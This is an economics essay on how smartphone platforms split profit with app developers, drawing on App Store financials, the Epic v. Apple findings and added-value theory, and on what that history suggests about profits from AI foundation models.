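# How smartphone platforms divided profit with app companies, and what this suggests about AI foundation models

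## Platforms, general-purpose technologies and the capture of value

When thousands of companies build products on a technology that one or two firms control, the owners of the technology may keep the profit, the companies that build on it may, or competition may push prices down until customers get most of the benefit. Smartphones are a large and recent example. Nearly every smartphone runs Apple's iOS or a version of Google's Android, and outside China most apps reach users through a store that one of these two companies runs. Since 2008, many thousands of businesses have sold games, subscriptions, taxi rides, meals and advertising through apps on the two systems.

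Economists and investors now ask how profit from artificial intelligence will be divided, as they did with smartphones. A small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train large AI models, and other businesses build products on them. If these developers hold a position like that of Apple and Google in smartphones, a few companies may collect much of the income that AI produces. Otherwise, more of it will go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers.

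### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that much of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention by its users. The definition comes from *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper by the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that was published as a journal article in 1995. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Each performs one generic function that is useful almost everywhere. Steam engines and electric motors deliver continuous rotary motion. Semiconductors carry out binary logic, which can replace the gears of a watch or do a bank's bookkeeping.

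Electric motors show why users' own inventions matter. Motors supplied less than 5 percent of installed horsepower in the United States at the turn of the twentieth century and more than 80 percent by 1930. Cheaper power was only part of the gain. A steam engine drove machinery through belts and shafts, so factory owners had to group their machines around it. With small electric motors, they could put each machine where the work required it, and they redesigned whole factories. Factory owners, rather than motor makers, invented the new layouts, because better motors had made the effort worthwhile.

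Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put this relationship into a simple model. Each industry that uses the technology, labelled *a*, chooses how far to advance its own methods, T_a, so as to maximise

π_a(w, z, T_a) − C_a(T_a),

where w is the price of the general-purpose technology, z is its quality, π_a is the industry's gross return and C_a is what it spends on research. The central assumption is that ∂²π_a/∂z∂T_a is positive. In words, a dollar of the user's own research earns more when the underlying technology is better. The link also runs the other way. As users advance they buy more of the technology, and its supplier then has more to gain from improving it.

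Two externalities follow, meaning effects on others that the price does not reflect. The vertical externality is between the inventor and its users. The inventor must charge more than marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, to recover its research costs, but a higher price reduces users' reward for their own inventions. Users have the right incentive to innovate when the price equals marginal cost, but the inventor then recovers none of its research costs. If the inventor could charge each customer exactly what the technology is worth to it, the inventor would earn the full social return and customers would have no reason to innovate. At any ordinary price in between, both sides invest less than would be best for them jointly.

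The horizontal externality is between the industries that use the technology. Each new industry that adopts it enlarges the market and so helps pay for improvements that benefit all the others, but no industry counts that benefit when it decides how much to buy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention the US Defense Department, which in the 1950s and 1960s was willing to pay electronics firms for components well beyond what anyone could then make, and whose purchases led to better components that other buyers later got too.

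Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's result that both sides invest too little depends on an assumption about how the inventor's share of the gains changes as quality rises. They defend this assumption as plausible but do not prove it in general. Still, their model accounts for how the split of profit between an inventor and its users changes the total, because the split affects what each side finds worth building.

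### Platforms, suppliers and shops

A general-purpose technology can reach its users through quite different kinds of business, and a platform is one of them. Hagiu and Wright (2015), in *Multi-Sided Platforms*, give a definition with two parts. A platform enables direct interaction between two or more distinct groups, such as app developers and phone owners, who keep control of the main terms on which they deal with each other. And each group affiliates with the platform, meaning that it makes some investment specific to it. A player buys a games console, a shopper drives to the mall, a developer spends months learning the iPhone's application programming interfaces. (An application programming interface, or API, is a defined set of requests that one program can send to another.)

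A shop such as a supermarket buys goods, sets their prices and decides how to display them. Shoppers deal with the supermarket rather than the manufacturers, so it fails the test of direct interaction and is not a platform. A shopping mall is a platform because its tenants own their stock and sell it to shoppers themselves, even if the mall's owner restricts what they may sell.

An ordinary supplier does not meet the affiliation test, because it has a relationship with only one side. Hagiu and Wright's example is the personal computer. Running a program required both Microsoft's Windows and Intel's processors, but developers wrote for Windows and made few if any choices specific to the processor. Microsoft therefore captured the network effects, in which more programs attracted more users and more users attracted more programs. When Intel tried to offer developers software extensions, Microsoft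 strongly opposed it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategic Decisions for Multisided Platforms* makes the same distinction between Amazon's Kindle, which both readers and publishers join, and E Ink, the company behind the Kindle's screen technology.

Debates about AI use the word "platform" more loosely. A platform owner is any firm that controls a technology others build on and sets the terms of access to it, and a downstream firm is a company whose product depends on that technology. This definition is convenient, but it covers both Microsoft and Intel, which had different kinds of control over the companies around them. Owning the platform is also not always the better business. Hagiu and Wright point out that some firms prefer to remain suppliers because attracting two interdependent groups is costly.

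### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which other firms can build products. Training begins with pre-training, an expensive stage in which the model learns from vast amounts of text or other data. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain that companies are willing to pay for pre-training because they can then adapt the same model to many tasks through fine-tuning, which costs far less.

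*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, describes the AI industry as a stack of four layers: computing hardware at the bottom, then data and its storage, then the foundation model, and applications at the top. For example, the paper places GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, in the model layer, and ChatGPT, a chatbot that gives people access to GPT-4, in the application layer.

Most downstream firms use a model through an API. Their software sends requests to servers run by the model's developer, or by a cloud company that hosts the model, and receives answers. They usually pay by usage, commonly per token, which is a piece of text that the model reads or writes. The downstream firm never holds a copy of the model, so it loses access if the supplier closes its account. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so others can run and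 adapt the model on machines they choose.

A law firm might subscribe to a contract-drafting program that calls a foundation model through an API. The law firm is the software company's customer. It may not know which model the program uses, and it has made no investment specific to that model. Under Hagiu and Wright's tests, the model maker here resembles Intel more than Microsoft. The same model maker may also run a chatbot that has its own users and admits outside services, and in that business it looks much more like the owner of a phone platform. An AI developer can therefore be "like Apple and Google" in some of its products and not in others.

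Whether AI is a general-purpose technology does not by itself determine who profits from it. The electric motor was a general-purpose technology, but no platform owner stood between factories and their customers. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) classed AI as an "enabling technology", Teece's term for a junior general-purpose technology, which might one day become a full one. Many economists would now say it has. Korinek and Vipra report an active debate among economists about how far any earlier technology is a useful guide to AI's economic effects.

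### How smartphones settled into two platforms

Nokia dominated the mobile phone market for a decade before 2007. In 2007 it still outsold Samsung by more than two and a half to one, according to figures in Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse*. Microsoft had offered a mobile operating system since 2000. According to Stratechery, Google bought Android, then a small company, because it feared Microsoft would dominate phones as it had dominated personal computers.

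When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, it did not let outside companies write programs that ran directly on the phone. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, told developers to make web pages for its browser instead. *The Evolution of Digital Platform Ecosystems*, a study of Apple's and Google's systems from 2007 to 2024, describes how hobbyists broke the phone's restrictions and distributed their own programs, which showed that people wanted them. In 2008 Apple reversed course, gave developers a software kit and opened the App Store. It kept control by making the store the only way to install such programs and by requiring its approval for each one. Google offered developers a kit and a store for Android in the same year.

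Apple makes its own phones and ties the software closely to them, while Google supplied Android to manufacturers such as Samsung, HTC and Motorola, gave up much control over the devices, and had to cope with incompatible versions of the system. Google's income came mainly from search advertising. Apple's came from selling phones and, increasingly, from services, including a commission, which is a percentage of app companies' sales. Apple set its commission at 30 percent when it introduced payments inside apps in 2009.

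Other phone makers had good factories and distribution but lacked apps. Stratechery argues that Nokia's and BlackBerry's systems were obsolete by 2009, and that the companies could have repaired their software but could not make developers write for it. Nokia turned to Microsoft's Windows Phone, and Microsoft later bought its phone business. Samsung adopted Android and prospered. This is one analyst's account, written in hindsight, and poor products surely also played a part. But it fits the theory of network effects. Developers preferred the systems with the most users, users preferred the systems with the most apps, and a third system had trouble attracting either. Two systems remained, and Apple took most of the profit from phones.

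### Value, revenue and profit

Disputes about who "won" from smartphones often confuse quantities that can differ widely. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $10 for a translation app and buys it for $6. The developer spends $1 on servers for that customer and pays the app store a $1 commission.

- The value created is $9, the $10 that the app is worth to the traveller less the $1 it costs to serve her.
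- Consumer surplus is $4, the difference between what she would have paid and what she did pay.
- The sale brings in revenue of $6.
- The developer's profit on the sale is $4, after servers and commission. The store receives $1, and its profit is whatever remains of that dollar after the cost of running the store.

Value capture means the part of the value that a firm keeps as profit. A platform owner can create a great deal of value and capture little of it, or the reverse. Operating margin is a useful measure for comparing companies of different sizes. It is profit after running costs, but before interest and tax, as a share of revenue. Pass-through is the share of a change in fees that shows up in the consumer's price. If an app store cut its commission by a dollar and the developer lowered the price by 40 cents, pass-through would be 40 percent.

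Revenue can be a misleading guide to profit. Teece reproduces a consultancy's estimate that the mobile industry took in about $3.3 trillion in 2014. Network operators received about $1 trillion, nearly twice as much as the companies that sold mobile content and apps, but they also had to build and run the networks. Teece cautions that the distribution of profit is much harder to establish than that of revenue.

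Most of the benefit from float glass went to other manufacturers and their customers rather than to Pilkington, the family-owned British company that introduced the process in 1959. By 1974, the process had cut production costs by about three quarters compared with the older method for plate glass. Pilkington held strong patents but could not make enough glass to supply the whole world, so it licensed the process widely at 6 percent of revenue.

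### Complementary assets and added value

Pilkington's difficulty is a common one. *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986), which business schools still teach, tries to explain why the company that invents something so often earns less from it than a rival or a partner. One factor is how easily others can imitate the invention, which depends on the law and the nature of the technology. Patents work well for new chemicals and simple mechanical devices, but they work less well for much else. Where imitation is easy, profit depends on complementary assets, the other things a product needs in order to sell, such as manufacturing, distribution, servicing or compatible software.

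The revised version of Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* opens with the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British firm EMI invented the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its lead there, and by the eighth year it had left the business to later entrants.

Teece classifies complementary assets by whether the asset and the invention depend on each other. A generic asset needs no tailoring to the invention. For example, a factory with general equipment can make almost any running shoe. Dependence runs in one direction for a specialised asset and in both for a cospecialised one, such as the repair shops that could service Mazda's rotary engine. The owner of a scarce specialised asset is in a strong position when an inventor needs it. Such an asset is a bottleneck, a stage that others must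 pass through with no good substitute, and profit tends to collect there. Profit can also move elsewhere. In Teece's 2018 discussion, a faster generation of wireless technology may raise the profits of video companies while the network operators bear the cost of new equipment.

Phones are cospecialised with apps as a whole, but not with each individual app. An iPhone without any apps would have failed in the market, as Nokia's phones did. Losing one particular flashlight app does the iPhone no harm, but the app's developer loses everything if it cannot reach iPhones. This difference can be measured by added value, which Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value‐based Business Strategy*, define as the total value all parties can create with a firm minus the total they can create without it. Under certain conditions, above all free competition among the parties, no firm can capture more than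 its added value, because the others would do better without it if it asked for more.

Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff illustrate the point in *The Added-Value Theory of Business* (strategy+business) with the glass in a laptop screen. Glass as a whole has enormous added value because no laptop works without it, but any one glassmaker adds only a few pennies because several others make the same thing.

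The same reasoning applies to platforms. Suppose a customer will pay $10 for a service that needs one platform and one app, neither of which costs anything to run. If there is one platform and two identical apps, the platform's added value is $10, because there is no service without it. Each app's added value is zero, because the other app could replace it. The apps will underbid each other until the platform can take all $10. If there are two identical platforms and one app, the app can take all $10 for the same reason. With one platform and one app, each has an added value of $10. They cannot both get $10, so they must bargain, and the theory does not determine how they will divide the money. They might split it equally, or the more patient of the two might get more.

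Small changes make the example more realistic. Suppose there are two platforms and one app, and the service is worth $10 on the better platform but only $7 on the weaker one. The better platform's added value is then $3, and the app keeps at least $7. Or suppose there is one platform and one app, but the app could earn $4 by selling through a website. The platform's added value falls to $6, and the app will not accept less than $4.

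| Firms in the market | Platform's added value | App's added value | Division of the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, two identical apps | $10 | $0 each | Platform can take all |
| Two identical platforms, one app | $0 each | $10 | App can take all |
| One platform, one app | $10 | $10 | They bargain |
| One app, two platforms, one of them worth only $7 | $3 for the better, $0 for the weaker | $10 | App keeps $7 or more |
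| One platform, one app that could earn $4 elsewhere | $6 | $10 | App keeps $4 or more |

When the example is applied to phones, the relevant number is how many good substitutes are available at the moment of the sale. Having two phone platforms favours apps less than it might seem, because most people carry a single phone and a developer cannot reach an iPhone owner through Android. For that sale there is one platform, and often there are several similar apps.

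The ceiling set by added value also applies at a single point in time, after everyone has built their products. If a platform owner took all $10 from every app this year, fewer developers would be willing to write apps next year. This is again Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's vertical externality, and it gives even a platform owner with no rival a reason to leave developers some of the value. *The Evolution of Digital Platform Ecosystems* treats the tension between encouraging outside invention and capturing value from it as the central problem Apple and Google had to manage.

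### The argument from smartphones to AI

Those who expect the profits of AI to concentrate often reason from what happened with phones. Their argument has four premises.

1. A few firms control something that nearly every downstream firm needs.
2. Downstream firms cannot leave those owners or go round them.
3. The owners can charge in proportion to the downstream firms' success.
4. The owners can take over the downstream markets they want.

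Azoulay and colleagues make a version of the argument that the owners of complementary assets take much of the profit. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep rivals out of foundation models for long, but they expect control of complementary assets to do so. They name six: computing power, the capacity to serve models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, large stocks of non-public data, and the data generated by users. They forecast that established firms will confine newcomers to the application layer, "in a pattern reminiscent of the smartphone industry". They see one way this could be avoided, which is if a large company such as Meta publishes its models to weaken its competitors.

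Control of a necessary input gives a firm little power if others sell the same input, as the example of the glassmakers shows. This is why the argument depends so heavily on the second premise, which can fail in several ways. Customers may have a low switching cost, which is what they lose in money, time or quality by changing supplier. They may multi-home, which means using several competing suppliers at once. Or they may find a bypass, a route to the platform's users that avoids its commission, as in the example of the app with a website.

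Charging in proportion to success matters because downstream firms differ so much in size. If a platform owner charged every developer the same fixed fee, it would have to set the fee low enough for small developers to afford, and would collect very little from the few that grew large. A percentage of sales solves this problem because the owner does not need to guess in advance which apps will succeed. A metered charge solves it only partly, because two companies that each buy a million tokens pay the same bill even if one turns the output into a product worth a hundred times as much.

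When a platform owner launches a product that competes with other firms on its platform, known as platform-owner entry, it strengthens its bargaining position even if it sells few copies. In the bargaining case of one platform and one app, if the owner writes an equally good app, the outside developer's added value drops to zero. *Fair gatekeeping in digital ecosystems* (2023) models a platform that charges outside developers for each sale and also sells its own competing apps. In AI, Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* reports that every major model provider has a policy allowing it to disconnect developers who compete with it. However, the same article describes the models as commodity products, which conflicts with the bargaining case's assumption of a single platform. According to Stratechery, Apple and Amazon have both bet that models will become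 commodities.

The conclusion weakens by degrees as the premises fail, and how it weakens depends on which one fails. If the second premise fails, an owner can charge roughly what its lead over the next best supplier is worth, like the better platform in the $7 example. If the third fails, the owner may still earn a good margin on each unit it sells, but the most successful downstream firms keep what they make beyond that.

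### The opposite reading of the same history

Others argue that the owners of the smartphone platforms left most of the value to other companies. Large companies grew up on the two platforms. Uber could hardly exist if its drivers and passengers didn't have smartphones, and Facebook and Instagram earn most of their advertising revenue from people using phones. Apple required developers to use its payment system for most digital goods and services sold within apps, but not for taxi rides, hotel rooms, groceries, clothes or advertising. On this view, most of the money people spent through apps was not subject to commission. The relevant measure is therefore the effective commission rate, which is the commission paid divided by all sales through apps, including those exempt from commission. It is far lower than the rate Apple and Google announced.

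Teece offers a broader reason to expect such an outcome. He argues that pioneers of general-purpose and enabling technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value, partly because no single firm can control all the complementary assets that so many uses require. The eventual uses may also be unclear at the start, and regulation may limit what the inventor can charge. AT&T, for instance, was regulated and licensed the transistor almost royalty-free. Inventors usually sell the technology to other businesses as an input, which makes it harder to charge each buyer what the technology is worth to them than with consumer products. Inventors are also in a weak bargaining position when they cannot credibly threaten to enter their customers' industries, and the threat becomes less credible as the number of industries grows.

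That last point bears on the fourth premise. Apple could write a music app or a map, but was unlikely to run a taxi fleet. Similarly, a model maker can probably build a coding assistant, but it is far less certain that it could also take over insurance, freight and hospital administration. Teece's evidence, however, consists mainly of individual cases, and Pilkington and AT&T licensed patents to manufacturers who then ran the process themselves. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells answers keeps more control than they did.

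The two readings disagree less about the facts than about which total to measure the platforms' share against. Apple and Google may have taken a large part of the profit on games and digital subscriptions but only a small part of the value of everything people did with their phones. A platform owner can also gain from sales on which it charges no commission. Free access for Uber made the iPhone more useful, and Apple could recover some of that value in the price of the phone. Google, as Teece notes, subsidised its system and profited from search advertising. A model maker that sells only API access has no phone or search page through which to collect such gains, so it can share in a customer's success only through the price of tokens.

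## Who earned what in the smartphone economy

Apple reports the iPhone's revenue but not its profit, and neither Apple nor Google routinely publishes its app store's profit. The available numbers come from company accounts, market researchers' estimates and documents made public in lawsuits. They cover different years and measure different things, so they cannot simply be added up, but they are good enough for rough comparisons of size.

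### Apple's profit from devices

Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) puts iPhone revenue at $254.1 billion, a little over half of the total, and net income for the year at $132.2 billion.

Apple splits its direct costs only between products and services. For the nine months to 27 June 2026, Apple (2026) reported product sales of $272.6 billion, which cost $163.8 billion to supply, and services sales of $91.7 billion, which cost $21.8 billion. Gross profit, which is sales minus these direct costs, was about $109 billion on products (a 40 percent margin) and $70 billion on services (a 76 percent margin). Services accounted for a quarter of sales but 39 percent of gross profit.

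Neither category exactly matches the smartphone business. Products include Macs, iPads and watches as well as phones, and services include cloud storage, music, repair plans and payments from Google as well as app store commissions. Gross profit is also calculated before subtracting the costs of research, marketing and administration. Still, Apple earned more gross profit from selling devices to consumers than from all its services, and only part of its services revenue comes from app developers.

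Apple also earns most of the profit among phone makers. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimated that in 2022 Apple sold 18 percent of the world's smartphones, took 48 percent of the revenue and earned 85 percent of the operating profit. Stratechery, which gives no data, is therefore roughly right that Apple earns "a bit under all of the total profits" in smartphones, but its estimate that Apple sells a bit under half of the units is far too high for the world as a whole. Counterpoint's comparison covers only phone makers, so it leaves out most of the money Google makes from smartphones, which comes from advertising.

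### The App Store's margin

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of app distribution and its 30 percent commission. The resulting ruling, *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), contains some of the most detailed public findings on the App Store's finances.

Ned Barnes, an expert witness for Epic, calculated that the App Store's operating margin was over 75 percent in fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2019. He reconstructed the store's accounts and used documents from the files of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. Apple objected that it kept no profit and loss statements for individual divisions and that the analysis was inaccurate. The court accepted the estimate as reasonable. Apple's own finance team had tracked the store's revenue and running costs, assigned it a share of company spending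 on research, information technology and overheads, and reached a largely consistent result. According to other documents, the margin was above 72 percent by fiscal 2013.

Apple's objection has some merit because the store shares many costs with the rest of the company. For example, the store could not exist without the iPhone's operating system, and accountants can reasonably disagree about how much of that system's cost to assign to the store. The court acknowledged that shared costs can be divided in several ways. But the margin would still be high after a large correction. If a store has $100 of revenue and $25 of costs, doubling the costs still leaves a margin of 50 percent.

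Barnes was less convincing when he compared the App Store with other online marketplaces. He found margins of roughly 20 to 30 percent at eBay, 29 to 50 percent at Alibaba and at most 12 percent at Etsy. The court thought these were poor comparisons, because none of those businesses depends on the same kind of digital sale. The stores run by Google, Sony and Nintendo would have been closer matches, but their owners did not report separate results in enough detail. The court nevertheless called Apple's margins "extraordinarily high". It did not treat them as proof of an illegal monopoly, and it rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims. (It did order Apple to change one of its rules under California law, with consequences that belong to the later history of commissions.)

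The margin applies to Apple's commission, not the full price customers pay. On a $100 purchase in a game, a 30 percent commission gives Apple $30 of revenue. At a 75 percent operating margin, about $22.50 of that is profit. The developer receives the other $70 and pays its own costs from that.

Most of this income comes from games. The court found that games produced about 70 percent of App Store revenue, and that fewer than 10 percent of the store's customers accounted for that 70 percent. Apple's internal figures for the third quarter of 2017 show how concentrated spending was across the whole store:

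| Spending in the quarter | Share of Apple accounts | Share of App Store billings |
|---|---|---|
| More than $450 | Under 0.5% | 53.7% |
| $15 to $450 | 7.4% | 41.5% |
| Less than $15 | 10.8% | 4.9% |
| Nothing | 81.4% | 0% |

Within games, 1 percent of players generated 64 percent of billings that year, spending an average of $2,694 each. The court described the App Store as "primarily a game store and secondarily an 'every other' app store". Apple's commission income thus depended on a small group of heavy spenders and on the companies that sold to them. The court found that Epic also profited immensely from *Fortnite* on Apple's devices, even after the commission.

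### Google Play and the payments for search

Google Play, the main app store on Android phones outside China, had a similar margin. A filing in a lawsuit by Utah and other states, made public in August 2021, put its 2019 revenue at $11.2 billion and its operating income at $7 billion, a margin of about 62 percent. The revenue included both commissions and advertising in the store. Google replied that the states were using the data to mischaracterise its business. The states had an interest in showing a high margin, and shared costs are again hard to divide. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, which had limited evidence, noted that Google Play also depended on games and a small number of heavy spenders.

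Google earns much more from searches. It pays phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies a share of its advertising revenue to make Google the default search engine, the one a browser uses unless the user chooses another. In *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about search, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that these payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

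An economist testifying for Google disclosed in 2023 that Apple received 36 percent of Google's revenue from searches in Safari, the iPhone's built-in browser. If this percentage applied throughout 2022, those searches brought Google about $56 billion, of which it kept about $36 billion after paying Apple and before its other costs. Apple took a larger percentage from Google, which owns the rival platform Android, than it charged game developers.

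Google paid because Apple controlled access to iPhone owners and could have sent their searches to a competitor such as Microsoft's Bing. In this deal Google was a downstream firm on Apple's platform, even though it owned Android. Apple spent very little to earn the payment, so most of it was profit. Google's revenue from iPhone searches includes the $20 billion it passed on to Apple, so adding that revenue to Apple's services revenue would count the $20 billion twice.

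### Sales through iPhone and iPad apps

The most widely quoted figure for sales through apps comes from a study that Apple paid for. In *Apple's Global App Store Ecosystem and Its Growth, 2025*, Burley, Caminade and von Wartburg (2026) estimate that apps on iPhones and iPads facilitated $1,437 billion of sales worldwide in 2025, up from $513 billion in 2019. The three economists, who work at the consulting firm Analysis Group, state that Apple supported the study and that the conclusions are their own.

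| Category | Sales in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| General retail | $673 billion | 47% |
| Travel | $165 billion | 12% |
| Food delivery and pickup | $120 billion | 8% |
| Groceries | $98 billion | 7% |
| Ride hailing | $64 billion | 4% |
| Digital payment fees | $16 billion | 1% |
| Advertising inside apps | $151 billion | 10% |
| Digital goods and services | $149 billion | 10% |

Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion as developers continue to thrive* (2026) emphasised that developers paid no commission on more than 90 percent of the $1.4 trillion. The claim is consistent with Apple's rules, which exempt physical goods and services, advertising, and digital subscriptions that people buy outside the store, such as on Spotify's website.

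The total is an estimate that depends on several choices about what to count. For retail, Burley and colleagues start with market researchers' estimates of online shopping, estimate the share that takes place in mobile apps, and assign part of that to Apple according to its share of devices. They consider this cautious because owners of Apple devices tend to spend more than owners of Android devices. For services that people use on several devices, they count sales according to where people use the service. If someone subscribes to Netflix on a laptop and sometimes watches on an iPhone, part of the subscription counts. The study leaves out Apple's own apps and, for physical goods and services, purchases made in web browsers.

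AppleInsider's *App Store ecosystem surges to $1.4 trillion globally in 2025* questions the inclusion of subscriptions bought outside the store and finds the description of the data sources vague. A critic of an earlier edition of the study, quoted in *App Store Study Shows 90% of What?* (2025), argues that the large total serves to warn lawmakers that regulating the store could harm the wider economy and to make Apple's commission look small. These criticisms are reasonable, but most of the total would remain without the subscriptions bought outside the store, because physical goods and services make up 79 percent of it.

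More seriously, these figures measure sales rather than profit. The $98 billion of groceries includes what supermarkets paid farmers and food manufacturers, as well as wages, rent and delivery. The $64 billion of ride hailing includes drivers' earnings. The study also counts some money twice. When a retailer advertises in one app and sells through another, the study counts both the sales and the advertising the retailer paid for out of them.

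The platform also did not cause all these sales. Someone who buys a week's groceries in an app might otherwise have ordered them on a website or gone to the shop. The relevant measure is the platform's added value in Brandenburger and Stuart's sense, meaning the value that would be lost without it. A study that records where purchases took place cannot measure this. The added value is probably large for ride hailing, because driver and passenger both need a phone with location tracking, but it is much smaller for buying a shirt.

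### The effective commission rate

The study's figures make it possible to put an upper limit on the effective commission rate. Let s be the share of sales on which Apple charges commission and r the average commission on those sales. The effective rate is then

e = s × r.

Burley and colleagues report that the share of sales subject to commission, s, is below 10 percent, and Apple's highest commission rate is 30 percent. Apple's effective rate on all sales is therefore below 3 percent, or less than about $43 billion on sales of $1,437 billion. The 10 percent that AppleInsider describes as Apple's take is the approximate share of sales subject to commission, and Apple receives only part of that amount.

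The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because Apple charges less than 30 percent on many sales. It charges 15 percent on subscriptions after the first year and on sales by developers in a programme for those earning up to $1 million a year. Lower rates may also have applied in 2025 to some purchases made through links in apps. If the average commission were 20 percent, the effective rate would be below 2 percent. The calculation leaves out commission on items people buy through the App Store but use elsewhere, because the study excludes those sales.

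The result depends heavily on which sales go into the denominator:

| Sales counted | Total in 2025 | Upper limit on commission as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| All sales in the study | $1,437 billion | 3% |
| Digital goods and in-app advertising | $300 billion | 14% |
| Digital goods only | $149 billion | 29% |

The headline rate of 30 percent and the effective rate of under 3 percent are both accurate, but they cover different sales. A company that sells extra lives in a game pays Apple the headline rate or the reduced one. The effective rate is Apple's share of all app commerce, most of which is shopping.

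A small share of sales can also be a large share of profit. The average operating margin of the sellers in the study is unknown, so take 5 percent as an illustration. At that margin, the sellers would have made about $72 billion in operating profit. Apple would have made about $32 billion on a commission of $43 billion, using the 75 percent margin from the Epic trial. That is nearly a third of the combined profit of Apple and the sellers. The effective rate alone therefore does not show that Apple captured little of the profit.

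### Inequality among app companies

Most app store income goes to a small number of publishers, the companies that release apps. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app revenue, put worldwide consumer spending in Apple's and Google's stores at about $22 billion in the third quarter of 2019. The top 1 percent of publishers that earned anything, 1,526 in all, received 93 percent of that spending. The other 151,056 shared about $1.5 billion, an average of roughly $10,000 each for the quarter.

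More recent figures for subscription apps show the same pattern. RevenueCat, which handles subscription payments for app developers, reported in 2025 that the top 5 percent of newly launched apps earned more than 400 times as much as the bottom quarter after their first year. Its data cover only its own customers' subscriptions, so they do not replace Sensor Tower's estimate for the whole market, but they suggest that the gap between successful and unsuccessful apps has not closed.

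This inequality also affects what developers pay. When Apple introduced a 15 percent rate for smaller developers, Sensor Tower estimated that about 98 percent of the companies paying commission would qualify, but that those companies had produced less than 5 percent of App Store revenue in 2019.

Both the average and the total can give a misleading idea of a typical developer's prospects. The sums above are also revenue before costs. Many game companies spend heavily on advertising for new players, often on Facebook, on Instagram or in other games, so a publisher near the top of the revenue rankings may pass much of its income to advertising companies.

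Some firms with no store revenue are very successful because they earn their money elsewhere. Banks offer free apps to serve their existing customers, and shops use them to sell goods. Sensor Tower's figures therefore cover inequality only among companies that sell through the app stores, rather than among all the companies that benefit from smartphones.

### Advertising and physical services

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, shows how much a downstream firm could earn without paying commission. In 2024 it made an operating profit of $69.4 billion on revenue of $164.5 billion, a margin of 42 percent. Nearly all the revenue came from advertising. Meta no longer reports the share of advertising revenue that comes from mobile devices, but it was already more than 90 percent in 2018.

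Apple takes no percentage of these advertising sales. Advertisers usually buy space directly from Meta, often on a website, and people who see the advertisements on their phones pay nothing, so no purchase passes through the App Store. Apple could still reduce Meta's revenue by restricting the data that Meta's apps collect, as Apple's later tracking rules did.

Uber is exempt from the app store commission because it sells a physical service. In 2024 its customers spent $162.8 billion on rides, deliveries and freight. Most of that money went to drivers, couriers and restaurants, leaving Uber with $44 billion in revenue and $2.8 billion in operating profit. A 30 percent commission on everything customers spent would have cost about $49 billion, more than Uber's entire revenue. Uber would have had to raise fares steeply, pay drivers much less, or take bookings outside the app.

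The exemption therefore let Meta and Uber avoid the commission that game companies pay on their sales. On a $100 purchase, a game company pays Apple $15 or $30, and Uber pays nothing. But the exemption did not guarantee a profit. Meta controls services that billions of people use and that advertisers cannot easily replace. Uber must pay a driver for every trip and competes with other ride companies, taxis and public transport. It did not report an annual operating profit until 2023.

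Some companies selling digital services also avoided the commission by signing up customers on their websites. Netflix and Spotify could do this because people already knew their names and used them on many devices. The maker of a new game that people discover in the App Store has a much harder time persuading them to leave the app to pay. Another critic quoted in *App Store Study Shows 90% of What?* complains that the minority of developers who must use Apple's payment system support the majority, who are "free riders". The critic is right about who pays commission, but free apps also help to sell phones, which gives game companies more customers.

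### Suppliers of components

Other companies make the parts for Apple's phones and assemble them. In 2011, Kenneth Kraemer, Greg Linden and Jason Dedrick estimated how the sale price of an iPhone 4 was divided. Apple kept 58.5 percent of the price as gross profit, and South Korean suppliers, including makers of screens and memory chips, kept 4.7 percent. Materials accounted for about 22 percent, and labour in China, where workers assembled the phone, for 1.8 percent. The researchers relied on published cost estimates and company accounts because the contracts are secret. The iPhone 4 also dates from 2010, and later phones contain different and more expensive parts.

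Suppliers tend to earn more when they are harder to replace. Hon Hai (Foxconn), which assembles a large share of iPhones, had an operating margin of about 3 percent in 2024. TSMC, which makes Apple's processors and those in many Android phones, had a margin of nearly 46 percent. These figures cover each whole company, and both have large businesses outside smartphones. Smartphones made up about 35 percent of TSMC's revenue that year. Still, the difference fits the principle in the laptop-glass example, since several companies can assemble a phone to Apple's standard but very few can make the most advanced chips.

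### Consumers

Consumers also received a benefit that these accounts don't include. Much of what people do on a phone is free at the time of use, so their spending is a poor measure of how much they value it.

Economists have tried to measure this by asking people how much money they would need to give up a service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers ran large online choice experiments with Americans and published the results in 2019. In the 2017 data, the median person needed $3,648 to go without digital maps for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $322 to go without social media. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but the researchers also made some real offers for Facebook and paid a few participants to stop using it for a month.

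These amounts do not measure the smartphone's own contribution, because people can read email on a laptop, and many used online maps before they had an iPhone. Respondents may also demand much more to give up something familiar than they would have paid to obtain it. The medians for different services cannot be added together, because losing maps and search at once would make a person worse off by a different amount than the sum of the two separate answers.

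The payment a person would need to leave a social media app can overstate how much the app benefits its users as a group. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that college students who used TikTok wanted an average of $59 to leave it for four weeks if other students stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. Someone may value an app mainly because being the only person without it is unpleasant, and users as a group may even be worse off with the app.

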